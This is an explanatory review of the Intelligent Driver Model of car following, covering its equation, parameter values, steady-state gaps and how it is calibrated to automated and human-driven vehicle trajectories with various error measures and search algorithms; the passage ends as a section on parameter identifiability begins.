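# Fitting the Intelligent Driver Model to automated and human-driven vehicles: time gaps, braking and collision risk

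## The Intelligent Driver Model and its parameters

A car-following model is a formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind another vehicle. Traffic researchers have written such formulas since the 1950s. The usual inputs are the follower's speed (v), the gap (s) from its front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed (Δv), which is the follower's speed minus the leader's and is positive when the gap is shrinking. The output is the follower's acceleration. A computer can simulate traffic, including queues and stop-and-go waves, by calculating this acceleration for every car on a road several times a second.

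The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) belongs to this family. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) proposed it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to account for jams on German freeways. Their data came from road detectors, which record flows and speeds at fixed points but don't track individual drivers over time. They simulated identical vehicles and reproduced the main kinds of jam, at least qualitatively, by varying only the drivers' desired time gap from place to place. The IDM was fitted to individual drivers later, which is a stricter test than reproducing traffic jams.

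The IDM caught on partly because it avoided faults that Treiber and colleagues identified in older models. In the earliest formulas, braking was proportional to the closing speed, so a driver travelling at the leader's speed would not back off however small the gap. Newell's model of 1961 avoided collisions but implied accelerations of around 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity. The optimal-velocity model of 1995 avoided crashes only if drivers adapted their speed within 0.9 seconds, whereas realistic adaptation takes 10 to 40 seconds. The IDM avoids these faults by reacting to both the gap and the closing speed, and it has only a few parameters, each with a plain meaning. It is also free of collisions unless preventing one would take more braking than a car can physically deliver. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count this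 as a strength for designing driver assistance and as a reason not to use the model for evaluating safety. They found 3,458 citations of the 2000 IDM paper by May 2025, more than for any other classic car-following model. The optimal-velocity model came next with 2,628.

Traffic engineers have used the IDM the longest. They use it to simulate bottlenecks, speed limits and the effect of vehicles that exchange data by radio. SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, includes the IDM as a built-in option, documented in Eclipse SUMO's *MSCFModel_IDM Class Reference*.

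Developers of self-driving software also use the IDM to control the other cars in their simulations. The simplest way to simulate those cars is to replay recorded traffic, but replayed cars cannot react. If the software under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may hit it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AETHER* that replay inflates collision rates but undercounts the collisions that the tested software causes. In their simulator, each car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, and then the IDM controls its braking. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the IDM to control the speed of every simulated vehicle. The resulting data train a planner for a real test car, so the developers' choice of IDM parameters may affect what the planner learns. *DriveZero* (2026) gives its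 IDM background cars a minimum gap of 1 m and a headway of 1.5 seconds.

Some recent papers favour learned models over the IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM traffic in the established nuPlan benchmark with agents that learned from data, to make the traffic more realistic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that a model trained on human driving behaves more like a human than rule-based agents such as the IDM.

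Both groups can start from published default values. However, Treiber and Kesting (2013) point out in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* that driving differs between countries, between vehicles and even between the morning and evening rush hour. They conclude that even the best model is inadequate for a specific task with its default parameters, which is why researchers fit the parameters to data.

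### The equation

The IDM gives the follower's acceleration as

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where s* is the gap that the driver would like to have at that moment:

s* = s0 + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))).

The term a[1 − (v/v0)^δ] describes driving on an empty road. At a standstill it equals a, the maximum acceleration, and it falls to zero as the speed reaches v0, the desired speed. The exponent δ determines how late the acceleration fades. With δ = 1 the acceleration decreases linearly with speed, while with a very large δ the car accelerates at a constant rate until it reaches v0. Treiber and colleagues chose δ = 4, and most later users have kept that value.

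The remaining term, −a(s*/s)², is the braking that the leader causes, and it depends only on the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap. When the actual gap is half the desired gap, this braking is 4a. Treiber and colleagues showed that with an exponent of 1 or less instead of 2, the model would lose its stabilising response to a rapid approach, and cars would collide.

The desired gap is the sum of three terms. The minimum gap s0 is the distance the driver leaves at a standstill. The term vT, where T is the desired time gap, grows with speed. The term vΔv/(2√(ab)) lengthens the desired gap when the follower is closing in on a slower vehicle. If a car travels at 20 m/s with T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration b of 1.5 m/s², its desired gap behind a leader at the same speed is 32 m. If the leader is 5 m/s slower, the third term adds about 41 m, which raises the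 desired gap to about 73 m. With an actual gap of 36 m and a desired speed of 30 m/s, the equation then gives a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². This is more than twice b, so b does not cap braking.

The model uses √(ab) so that a cancels. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle fast enough for the last term of the desired gap to dominate, Δv equals v. Dividing that term by the gap s, squaring the result and multiplying by a gives a deceleration of v⁴/(4bs²), in which b is the only parameter.

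Treiber and colleagues did not include the max in 2000. Treiber and Kesting include it in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of their textbook, for cases such as a leader that is much faster than the follower. Suppose the car from the last example, at 20 m/s, has a leader 30 m ahead that is pulling away at 30 m/s. Without the max, the closing-speed term is so negative that s* is −50 m. Squaring removes the sign, so the follower brakes at almost 2 m/s² even though the gap is growing. With the max, s* stays at 2 m and the follower accelerates at 0.8 m/s², as a driver normally would.

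The formula also gives a negative acceleration to a car that has stopped with slightly less than s0 in front of it, so the car would roll backwards. Real drivers stay where they are until the leader moves. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) proves that negative speeds can arise, and that in some cases the solution breaks down after a finite time. The usual remedy, given on the page *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* on a simulation website that Treiber runs, is to hold the car at zero speed whenever the next time step would make its speed negative.

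### Typical values

Published defaults agree on some parameters and differ widely on others. The values below are for cars on a freeway.

| Parameter | Unit | Treiber and colleagues | Treiber and Kesting (textbook) | *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v0 | km/h | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Desired time gap T | s | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Minimum gap s0 | m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
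| Maximum acceleration a | m/s² | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Comfortable deceleration b | m/s² | 1.67 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Exponent δ | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The desired speed depends on the road. For city traffic, the textbook lowers it to 54 km/h and keeps the other parameters the same, assuming that a driver who is aggressive on the highway is probably aggressive in town too. German driving schools recommend a time gap T of 1.8 seconds, and Treiber's website gives realistic values from 2 seconds down to 0.8 seconds "and even below".

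Treiber and colleagues meant the maximum acceleration, a, to represent everyday driving, not the limit of the engine. With a = 0.73 m/s², a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, while an averagely powered car at full throttle needs 10 to 20 seconds. The website's value of 0.3 m/s² is even lower and deliberately unrealistic, because a low a makes simulated traffic more prone to the stop-and-go waves that the website is meant to demonstrate. The page gives 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as the realistic range. A "typical" IDM value may therefore describe how people drive, or it may have been chosen to make a simulation interesting.

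Each parameter mainly affects one kind of driving: v0 affects driving on an open road, T steady following, s0 queuing, and a and b changes in speed. This makes the IDM attractive for comparing drivers, since a difference in T should reflect a difference in how closely two people follow. However, the fitted values also depend on the fitting method.

The IDM has no reaction time and assumes that the gap and closing speed are known without error. The radar of an adaptive cruise control measures these same two quantities. Treiber and Kesting's textbook concludes that the plain IDM resembles such a controller more than it resembles a person, and engineers have driven real cars with an extended version on public roads. The equation therefore suits automated vehicles rather better than human drivers. Even for human drivers, however, Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models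 using Trajectory Data*, found that adding a reaction time hardly changed the fit to three recordings of city driving in Stuttgart. They attributed this to drivers anticipating what comes next.

### The steady-state gap

Suppose the leader holds a constant speed and the follower has settled in behind. Then the closing speed is zero, the acceleration is zero, and the desired gap reduces to s0 + vT. The IDM equation becomes

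0 = 1 − (v/v0)^δ − ((s0 + vT)/s)².

Moving the last term to the other side and taking the square root gives (s0 + vT)/s = √(1 − (v/v0)^δ), and so

s = (s0 + vT) / √(1 − (v/v0)^δ).

The gap in steady traffic does not depend on the acceleration parameter a or the braking parameter b, so two drivers who differ only in these will follow at the same distance.

The denominator is less than 1 for any moving car, so the gap the model produces is always larger than the desired gap s0 + vT. This is because at a steady speed below v0 the empty-road half of the equation still gives some acceleration, which the braking half has to cancel. Near v0 this acceleration is very small, so little braking is needed to cancel it and the gap is large. At v0 the gap becomes infinite.

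Treiber and Kesting regard this as a flaw, because T "loses its meaning as the desired time gap" near the desired speed. Their Improved Intelligent Driver Model changes the acceleration function, without adding parameters, so that the steady gap equals s0 + vT at every speed below v0. Values of T fitted with the two versions are therefore not quite interchangeable.

### Desired time gap, time gap and time headway

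Three easily confused quantities, all in seconds, describe how closely one car follows another. T is a parameter of the Intelligent Driver Model. The time gap is the measured gap divided by the follower's speed. The time headway is the gap plus one vehicle length, divided by the follower's speed, and corresponds to the time between the two cars' front bumpers passing the same point on the road.

A 5 m long car with v0 = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m and δ = 4, travelling steadily at 20 m/s, has a desired gap of 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The speed ratio is 2/3, its fourth power is 0.198, and the square root of 1 − 0.198 is 0.896, so the steady-state gap is 32/0.896 = 35.7 m. The time gap is therefore 35.7/20 = 1.79 s. The time headway, which includes the car's length, is 40.7/20 = 2.04 s.

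The half second or so between T and the time headway has three sources. The minimum gap contributes 0.10 seconds, the square root 0.19 and the length of the car 0.25. These shares shift with speed, as the same driver at other steady speeds shows:

| Speed (m/s) | T (s) | Gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Time headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 17.1 | 1.71 | 2.21 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 35.7 | 1.79 | 2.04 |
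| 25 | 1.5 | 54.9 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| 28 | 1.5 | 89.6 | 3.20 | 3.38 |

This driver's time gap is always longer than 1.5 seconds, with a minimum of 1.68 seconds at about 14 m/s. An observer who took the measured time gap as T would overestimate T at every speed, slightly in town and by a factor of two near the desired speed. The observer would also conclude that the driver becomes more cautious at high speed, although the driver has not changed.

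Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Treiber and colleagues called T the "safe time headway" in 2000, while Kesting and Treiber called it a desired time gap in 2008, which is the better name because T excludes vehicle length. Zhou and colleagues use "desired time headway" both for T and for the whole desired gap s* divided by speed. A study that reports a headway of 2 seconds for automated cars and one that reports a T of 1.5 seconds for human drivers may therefore be describing identical driving.

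### Pair types and levels of automation

Comparing automated vehicles (AVs) with human-driven vehicles (HVs) requires knowing the type of both the leading and the following vehicle. The four combinations are HV–HV, AV–HV, HV–AV and AV–AV, with the follower written first, so AV–HV is an automated vehicle following a human-driven one.

The IDM has no variable for the type of leader, so if people keep a different distance behind a driverless car, the model can represent this only through different parameter values. Researchers therefore fit each pair type separately. However, a difference between HV–AV and HV–HV values could come from how the leaders drove, even if the followers' habits were the same, because a follower has little to react to when its leader drives smoothly.

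Automated vehicles vary widely in capability and are usually classified on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, is Level 1 (driver assistance) when it works alone and Level 2 (partial automation) when combined with lane centring. According to SAE's accompanying chart (2021), the person at the wheel is driving in both cases, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the system drives but may prompt the person to take over.

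Driverless operation begins at Level 4, which the chart illustrates with a local driverless taxi. In *Levels of Automation*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes such a system as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with no human driver needed. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. Neither level is for sale to private buyers. NHTSA says that even the highest automation available to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention. Trajectories of privately owned "automated" cars therefore show driver assistance, while driverless trajectories come from fleets such as robotaxis.

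A fitted T means something different for a car with adaptive cruise control than for a driverless taxi. In the car, the following distance is largely an engineering setting, produced by a control law that may be much like the IDM. The taxi's software also responds to pedestrians, junctions and the cars alongside when it chooses a speed, so an IDM fitted to the taxi summarises its behaviour without describing how the software produces it.

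SAE assigns the automation level to the feature in use, not to the vehicle. A car equipped for Level 2 is a human-driven vehicle while its driver steers and brakes manually, so a data set that sorts cars by make and model will misclassify it. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment, so the hardest braking recorded for a human-driven vehicle may have been automatic.

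## How the model is fitted to a recorded trajectory

Calibration means finding the parameter values with which a model best reproduces recorded driving. For the IDM, these are usually v0, T, s0, a and b, with δ fixed at 4. No formula gives them directly, because a simulated car's position at any moment depends on everything it did before. Researchers therefore use a computer to simulate the driver with one set of values, measure how far the simulation deviates from the recording, and repeat with new values, often thousands of times. They choose which error to measure and which values to allow, and both choices affect the fitted values.

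### The calibration loop

The recording needs to cover only two cars, one following the other, and give the follower's speed and its gap to the leader at regular intervals, often every tenth of a second. The leader's speed can be calculated from these because the gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds.

1. The simulated follower starts with the speed and gap that the real follower had at the first instant.
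2. The IDM turns the simulated speed, gap and closing speed into an acceleration.
3. The program updates the speed and moves the car forward at the average of its old and new speeds.
4. The leader moves exactly as it did in the recording. The distance from its rear bumper to the simulated car's front bumper is the new gap.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the recording ends. The program then reduces the mismatch between simulated and recorded driving to one number, the objective function.

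Suppose the simulated car drives at 10 m/s, 15 m behind a leader doing 9 m/s, with v0 = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². Its desired gap is 21.1 m, so the IDM makes it brake at about 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second the car has slowed to 9.9 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 14.9 m, and the next step starts from these values. After the first instant, the real follower's trajectory is used only for scoring, so if the simulated car brakes too late, the next steps start from the shorter gap that results.

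A quicker method skips the simulation. It puts the recorded speed, gap and closing speed into the IDM at every instant and compares the resulting acceleration with the recorded one. Treiber and Kesting call this local calibration, and they call fitting with the full simulation global calibration. In 2013 they tried both on the same recording of a driver in Stuttgart. The local method gave a = 0.51 m/s², b = 1.47 m/s² and T = 1.02 s. The global method, which measured error in the gap, gave a = 1.46 m/s², b = 0.63 m/s² and T = 1.27 s, so the values of a and b roughly swapped.

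They trust the global result more. Recorded accelerations usually come from differences between successive speeds, which magnifies measurement noise. The local method also doesn't penalize unrealistic parameters enough. A car with a = 0, which ignores its leader and never changes speed, still fits the accelerations reasonably well. In a full simulation, the same car would crash or never move off.

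Lane changes need special treatment because the recorded gap jumps when a new vehicle replaces the leader. In one Stuttgart recording, the leader turns into a side street after 144 seconds. Treiber and Kesting's program adds the recorded jump to the simulated gap and continues the simulation. They also tried resetting the simulated car to the recorded speed and gap, which made little difference to the result.

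The recording can be fairly coarse. When Treiber and Kesting thinned the data from ten points a second to one, T changed only from 1.20 to 1.22 seconds. But with one point every five seconds, T fell to 0.87 seconds, s0 rose from 1.53 to 3.12 m and the error in the gap rose from 17% to 32%.

### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Trying every combination of ten values for each of five parameters would take 100,000 simulations, and the grid would still be coarse. A genetic algorithm needs far fewer because it concentrates on combinations that fit the trajectory well. Its terms come from natural selection. An "individual" is one complete set of parameter values, and a "population" is a collection of such sets.

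Kesting and Treiber describe the version they used in 2008. The program runs the calibration loop once for every individual and records its score, or fitness. It then draws pairs at random, favouring the fitter individuals, and recombines each pair into a new one. If one parent has T = 1.2 s and s0 = 3 m and the other has T = 1.6 s and s0 = 2 m, a child might receive T = 1.2 s and s0 = 2 m. The program then randomly alters some of the values, a step called mutation, so that the search can reach values neither parent had. Only the best individual passes to the next generation unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. The program runs for a fixed number of generations, then continues until the best score has not improved for a set number of generations.

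The search also needs limits on the parameter values. Kesting and Treiber allowed v0 between 1 and 70 m/s, T between 0.1 and 5 seconds, s0 between 0.1 and 8 m, and both a and b between 0.1 and 6 m/s². These limits exclude negative and absurd values, and Kesting and Treiber meant them to be wide enough to include the best solution.

Some parameter sets make the simulated car hit its leader. If the simulation continued after the collision, such a set might still have a small error, because the car could pass through the leader and end up near the right place. Kesting and Treiber therefore added a large penalty to the error whenever a collision occurred, so that the algorithm would reject these sets. The plain IDM rarely needs the penalty. They included it mainly for a second model they tested, the Velocity Difference Model, which produces collisions with some parameter values.

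Genetic algorithms are popular but not always necessary. If the error changes smoothly with the parameters and has a single minimum, a program can find it by using the slope of the error to adjust the parameters step by step. Treiber and Kesting found that the IDM's error behaved this way on two complete recordings, and the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a standard slope-based method, then fitted five parameters to 3,000 data points in about 20 milliseconds. A genetic algorithm is safer when the error has several local minima, but it involves chance and doesn't guarantee the best solution. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warns that a different algorithm or starting point can produce different parameters. As a check, *On the calibration of stochastic car following models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends repeating the search from several starting points.

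### Three measures of the error in the gap

Kesting and Treiber compared three ways of scoring each simulation by its gaps. In the formulas, s_sim is the simulated gap, s_data is the recorded gap, and ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average over the whole recording.

- Relative error: √⟨((s_sim − s_data) / s_data)²⟩
- Absolute error: √(⟨(s_sim − s_data)²⟩ / ⟨s_data⟩²)
- Mixed error: √(⟨(s_sim − s_data)² / s_data⟩ / ⟨s_data⟩)

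The relative error divides each deviation by the gap at that moment. A 5 m deviation is a 100% error if the driver left a 5 m gap, but a 5% error if the gap was 100 m. This measure therefore gives most weight to queues and slow traffic. The absolute error divides by the average gap of the whole recording, so a 5 m deviation counts the same everywhere. Fast driving usually dominates this measure because deviations in metres tend to be larger at large gaps. The mixed error is a compromise between the two.

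If a vehicle spends half of a recording in a queue at a gap of 5 m and half in moving traffic at a gap of 45 m, and the simulated gap is always off by 2 m, the relative error is 28%, the mixed error 13% and the absolute error 8%. The queue accounts for 99% of the squared error under the relative measure, 90% under the mixed measure and half under the absolute measure.

Treiber and Kesting later replaced the relative error with the difference between the logarithms of the simulated and recorded gaps, which is less sensitive to outliers. The relative error also penalizes overshoot more than undershoot, because a simulated gap twice the recorded one gives an error of 100%, while a gap half the size gives 50%. The logarithmic difference has the same magnitude in both cases.

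*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) applies the same three error measures to US trajectories, but its absolute error divides by the average of the squared gaps and takes no square root. For the recording above, this version would give 0.4% instead of 8%. Minimising either version gives the same parameters for a given trajectory, but the absolute errors reported in the two papers are not directly comparable.

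### Why fitting the gap also corrects the speed

A simulation that fits the gap closely also fits the average speed closely. The leader's motion is fixed, so the error in the gap is the follower's speed error added up over time. If the simulated gap is never more than 1 m off, its error can change by at most 2 m in any 20 seconds, so the average speed over that time can be off by at most 0.1 m/s.

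A model that matches the recorded speed closely can still get the gap wrong. A car that is only 0.1 m/s too slow for 200 seconds falls 20 m behind. An IDM car would normally correct such a drift, but it might settle at the wrong distance. Behind a leader at a steady 10 m/s, followers with T = 1.2 s and T = 1.5 s both settle at 10 m/s, but the second is about 3 m further back. A score based on speed cannot distinguish them once they have settled. Treiber and Kesting reject speed as the basis for global calibration because it is insensitive to s0 and T, the parameters that control the gap and are needed to compare following distances.

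*Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) points out that many studies, especially those of adaptive cruise control, have fitted the model by minimising the error in speed. The paper proposes minimising the speed and gap errors together and plotting the trade-off between them. A fitted time gap T from a study that used speed alone is less trustworthy than one from a study that used the gap.

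Models with built-in randomness may be an exception. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the IDM in which the desired time gap jumps at random, and scored each parameter set by the best of 200 simulated runs. In the test runs, the average gap error was 1.3 m for parameters fitted to the gap and 1.6 m for parameters fitted to speed, but the difference was not statistically significant. They recommend trying both and keeping the better result.

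### Three drivers in Stuttgart

Kesting and Treiber's data came from a car with a radar sensor at the front, which the company Bosch had sent along a fairly straight one-lane road in Stuttgart during an afternoon rush hour in 1995. Three people drove it, for 250, 400 and 300 seconds, through traffic with several stops at red lights. The IDM values that fitted best were:

| Recording | Error measure | Error (%) | v0 (m/s) | T (s) | s0 (m) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) |
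|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relative | 24.0 | 70.0 | 1.07 | 2.41 | 1.00 | 3.21 |
| 1 | Mixed | 20.7 | 69.9 | 1.12 | 2.33 | 1.23 | 3.20 |
| 1 | Absolute | 20.7 | 70.0 | 1.03 | 2.56 | 1.40 | 3.73 |
| 2 | Relative | 28.7 | 69.8 | 1.51 | 2.63 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Mixed | 26.2 | 69.9 | 1.43 | 2.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Absolute | 25.6 | 69.9 | 1.26 | 3.40 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | Relative | 18.0 | 16.1 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
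| 3 | Mixed | 13.0 | 16.1 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Absolute | 11.2 | 16.4 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The errors range from 11% to 29%, which was typical of earlier studies. A lower percentage within one recording doesn't mean a better fit, because each row uses a different error measure. The desired speeds of about 70 m/s in the first two recordings are just the limit of the search range.

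The fitted parameters depend on the choice of error. For Recording 2, the relative error gives a desired time gap T of 1.51 seconds and a minimum gap s0 of 2.63 m, while the absolute error gives 1.26 seconds and 3.40 m. The larger s0 partly compensates for the smaller T. The desired gaps s0 + vT are equal at about 3 m/s, but at 10 m/s they are 17.7 m and 16.0 m, a difference of 1.7 m. At 30 m/s the difference would be 6.7 m, although the recording contains mostly gaps of less than 20 m and provides little evidence about such speeds. The difference of 0.25 seconds in T could be mistaken for a real difference between two kinds of vehicle, so comparing T between automated and human-driven cars requires the same objective function for both.

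Kesting and Treiber also fitted the Velocity Difference Model, whose parameters changed more with the error measure than the IDM's did. In this model, a driver adjusts towards a speed that suits the current gap, with a correction for the closing speed. On recording 2 it fitted about as well as the IDM, with errors between 26% and 29%, but its desired speed was 11.7 m/s under the relative error, 49.5 m/s under the mixed error and 9.6 m/s under the absolute error. Kesting and Treiber concluded that a model should have parameters that stay stable when the error measure changes, as well as a low error.

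They then tested each recording with the parameters fitted to the other two, using the mixed error. For recording 3, the IDM's error rose from 13% with the recording's own parameters to 27% with those from recording 2 and 41% with those from recording 1. For recording 1, it rose from 21% to 29% with either of the other sets. The Velocity Difference Model did worse, and one of its transferred sets caused a collision, for which the crash penalty raised the error to 3,840%.

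Some error remains even with a driver's own parameters, and Kesting and Treiber attribute a large part of it to drivers changing how they drive over time. The driver in recording 3 stopped at three red lights and left 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m to the car in front. A model with a single minimum gap s0 cannot match all three. They calculated that the best compromise, about 1.46 m, leaves a relative error of at least 7.9%. That figure covers only the standstills, which make up about 15% of the recording. If the model matched the rest of the drive perfectly, the error over the whole drive would be about 3%, a small part of the 18% in the table. The three stops show that the driver varied, but they don't establish how much of the error this explains.

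Stronger evidence comes from a 2021 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had one person follow an automated car nine times along a 1.5 km test road. The automated car repeated the same speed profile each time. The driver's speeds did not differ significantly between any two runs, but the gaps differed significantly in 31 of the 36 possible pairs of runs. Since the driver, road and leader were the same, a single T can only be an average for that driver.

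Cars under adaptive cruise control should be more consistent than human drivers. For that reason, He, Montanino and colleagues (2021) used them in *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* to compare 90 models, including variants of the IDM, on seven platoon experiments with Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Tesla cars. Adding a perception delay improved the fit more than most other extensions, whereas a reaction time had hardly helped with the Stuttgart drivers. Models based on an older formula by Gipps fitted best. The IDM models were the most robust, with almost no crashes when He and colleagues simulated one trajectory using parameters fitted to another from the same car.

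He and colleagues note that, in earlier work, errors varied more between trajectories than between models. Average errors are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models*, show that five models with nearly identical error distributions can still have a clear ranking, because each does well on different trajectories and the differences cancel out in the total. They compare the models on one trajectory at a time. A model's score is its error minus the best model's error, divided by the median error minus the best model's error. If the best model is 1 m off and the median model 2 m, a model that is 1.5 m off scores 0.5. This scaling makes scores comparable between trajectories that are easy and hard to reproduce. They applied the method to 800 variants of the IDM and also found that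 accuracy in ordinary driving trades off against accuracy in dangerous situations. The parameters that best reproduce everyday following are therefore not necessarily the best for studying near-crashes.

### Adding metres to metres per second

A more recent study uses a different kind of score. Bafandkar and Talebpour (2025), in *Charging While Driving Lanes*, wanted to simulate how lanes that charge electric vehicles on the move would affect traffic. They fitted the IDM to human-driven cars and diesel trucks on Interstate 294 in Chicago, using aerial recordings from a US data set, and then described the fitted values with probability distributions. Their genetic algorithm had a population of 80, ran for 40 generations and used a mutation rate of 0.1, which comes to about 3,200 simulations for each vehicle. It looked for the parameters with the highest value of

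f = 1 / (1 + Σ(|position error| + |speed error|)),

where the sum runs over all time steps of the recording.

The sum adds metres to metres per second, so the relative weight of position and speed depends on the units rather than on a judgement about which error matters more. For a trajectory of 200 time steps, with errors of 1 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed at every step, the positions contribute 200 to the sum and the speeds 20, so f = 1/221, or about 0.0045. Position makes up 91% of the total, and reducing its error by a tenth would improve the score as much as eliminating the speed error. If the speeds were in kilometres per hour, the same errors would give a sum of 272 and position's share would drop to 74%.

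This unintended effect does little harm here. The leader's position is fixed, so an error of 1 m in the follower's position is also an error of 1 m in the gap. The function therefore works mostly as an absolute error in the gap, which is the better quantity to fit. It uses absolute deviations instead of squared ones, so a few moments with large errors affect it less.

The fitness score f = 1/(1 + sum) falls as the sum of errors rises, so maximizing f selects the same parameters as minimizing the sum. The score lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match. This form may affect how quickly a genetic algorithm finds those parameters, since algorithms that choose parents in proportion to fitness depend on the ratios between scores.

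The scores of different trajectories are not comparable, however. A 400-step recording with the same errors per step has a sum of 440 and a score of 0.0023, half that of the shorter original. Keeping only every tenth data point of the original would raise its score almost tenfold, to 1/23, without changing the quality of the fit. A study that discarded fits below a fixed score would mainly discard long recordings. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would remove the problem and leave the best parameters for each trajectory unchanged. Kesting and Treiber's three measures already average over time.

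### Guidelines and hidden choices

In *About calibration of car-following dynamics of automated and human-driven vehicles*, Punzo, Zheng and Montanino (2021) ranked the many scores in use. They collected every objective function they found in the literature, added some new ones, and tested them with two car-following models and two adaptive cruise control algorithms on four data sets, which included both automated and human-driven vehicles. They ranked the options by Pareto efficiency, under which one option beats another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The results were consistent across all the experiments, so they wrote a guideline on which settings to adopt and which to avoid, and published their code and data. The guideline is based on 39 vehicle trajectories, which is not many for a general rule.

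According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, the guideline recommends errors in plain units over percentage errors. Together with earlier work that favours fitting to the gap, this supports using the root mean square error of the gap in metres. Kesting and Treiber's absolute error divides this by the average recorded gap, which is constant for each trajectory, so both errors are smallest at the same parameter values. For the driver in recording 2, following the guideline would therefore give T = 1.26 s rather than 1.51 s.

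Some studies still use percentage errors, sometimes for good reasons. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018), which covers 2,100 car-following periods from 42 drivers, uses a percentage error in the gap so that its results can be compared with those of a similar earlier study. Two published values of T may therefore be based on different error measures, even when both studies used the IDM and a genetic algorithm.

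In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, a working paper from August, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) argue that "automatic" calibration is largely an illusion. Researchers set the parameter ranges, leave out parameters they consider unimportant and tune the starting conditions by hand, and they rarely document any of this. A reader then cannot tell whether a good result comes from the algorithm or from the person using it. Of the papers they reviewed that proposed a new calibration method, only one compared it with more than one earlier method.

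Their remedy is AutoTune, a public benchmark for simulations of whole highways. Fitting a highway simulation is a broader task than fitting one following vehicle because it also requires values for traffic demand, lane changing and technical settings such as the time step. The smallest test is a 1.3 km on-ramp with 400 vehicles over eight minutes. The traffic to be matched is itself simulated, so a perfect fit is possible. The table gives the average errors on this test, where lower is better.

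| Method | Vehicle counts | Distribution of headways | Speeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Bayesian fit of the IDM | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9 |
| SPSA | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1 |

SPSA changes all the parameters at once in random directions and moves towards lower error. It had the lowest error in the vehicle counts, which Hickert and colleagues had tuned it to match, but its error in the speeds was almost twice that of the genetic algorithm. The Bayesian method estimates a range of plausible IDM values from individual trajectories, and it matched the counts less well than SUMO's defaults. This is weak evidence against fitting trajectories, because the other methods could adjust to this road while the Bayesian values stayed fixed.

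In a separate experiment, Hickert and colleagues made 10% changes to settings that calibration studies usually ignore, and the percentage error in the simulated speeds could more than double. One such setting is the time step. SUMO sets the drivers' reaction time equal to it by default, so changing the step can also change how the drivers behave. On a larger road, a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, the best calibrated simulations did not reproduce the stop-and-go waves in the real traffic at all, although the paper so far gives numerical scores only for the small network.

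Fitting a single follower avoids many of these difficulties, since there is no demand to estimate and no lane-changing model to tune. The search ranges are still a manual choice, and they differ considerably:

| Parameter | Kesting and Treiber | Zhou and colleagues (2023) | Hickert and colleagues, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (s) | 0.1 to 5 | 0.1 to 2.3, varying at random | 0.2 to 3 |
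| s0 (m) | 0.1 to 8 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 to 5 |
| a (m/s²) | 0.1 to 6 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
| b (m/s²) | 0.1 to 6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1 to 6 |

Five of the nine values of b from Stuttgart are below 1 m/s². A search with the limits in the last column could not have found them and would have shifted the other parameters to compensate.

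## Which fitted parameters the data can determine

A search algorithm returns a value for every IDM parameter, even if the recording contains no evidence about it. A parameter is identifiable if the recorded driving depends on it enough that a wrong value would clearly worsen the fit. Otherwise many values fit about equally well, and the algorithm stops at one of them more or less arbitrarily. Often it stops at the edge of the search range, and such a boundary solution usually means that the data do not determine the parameter.

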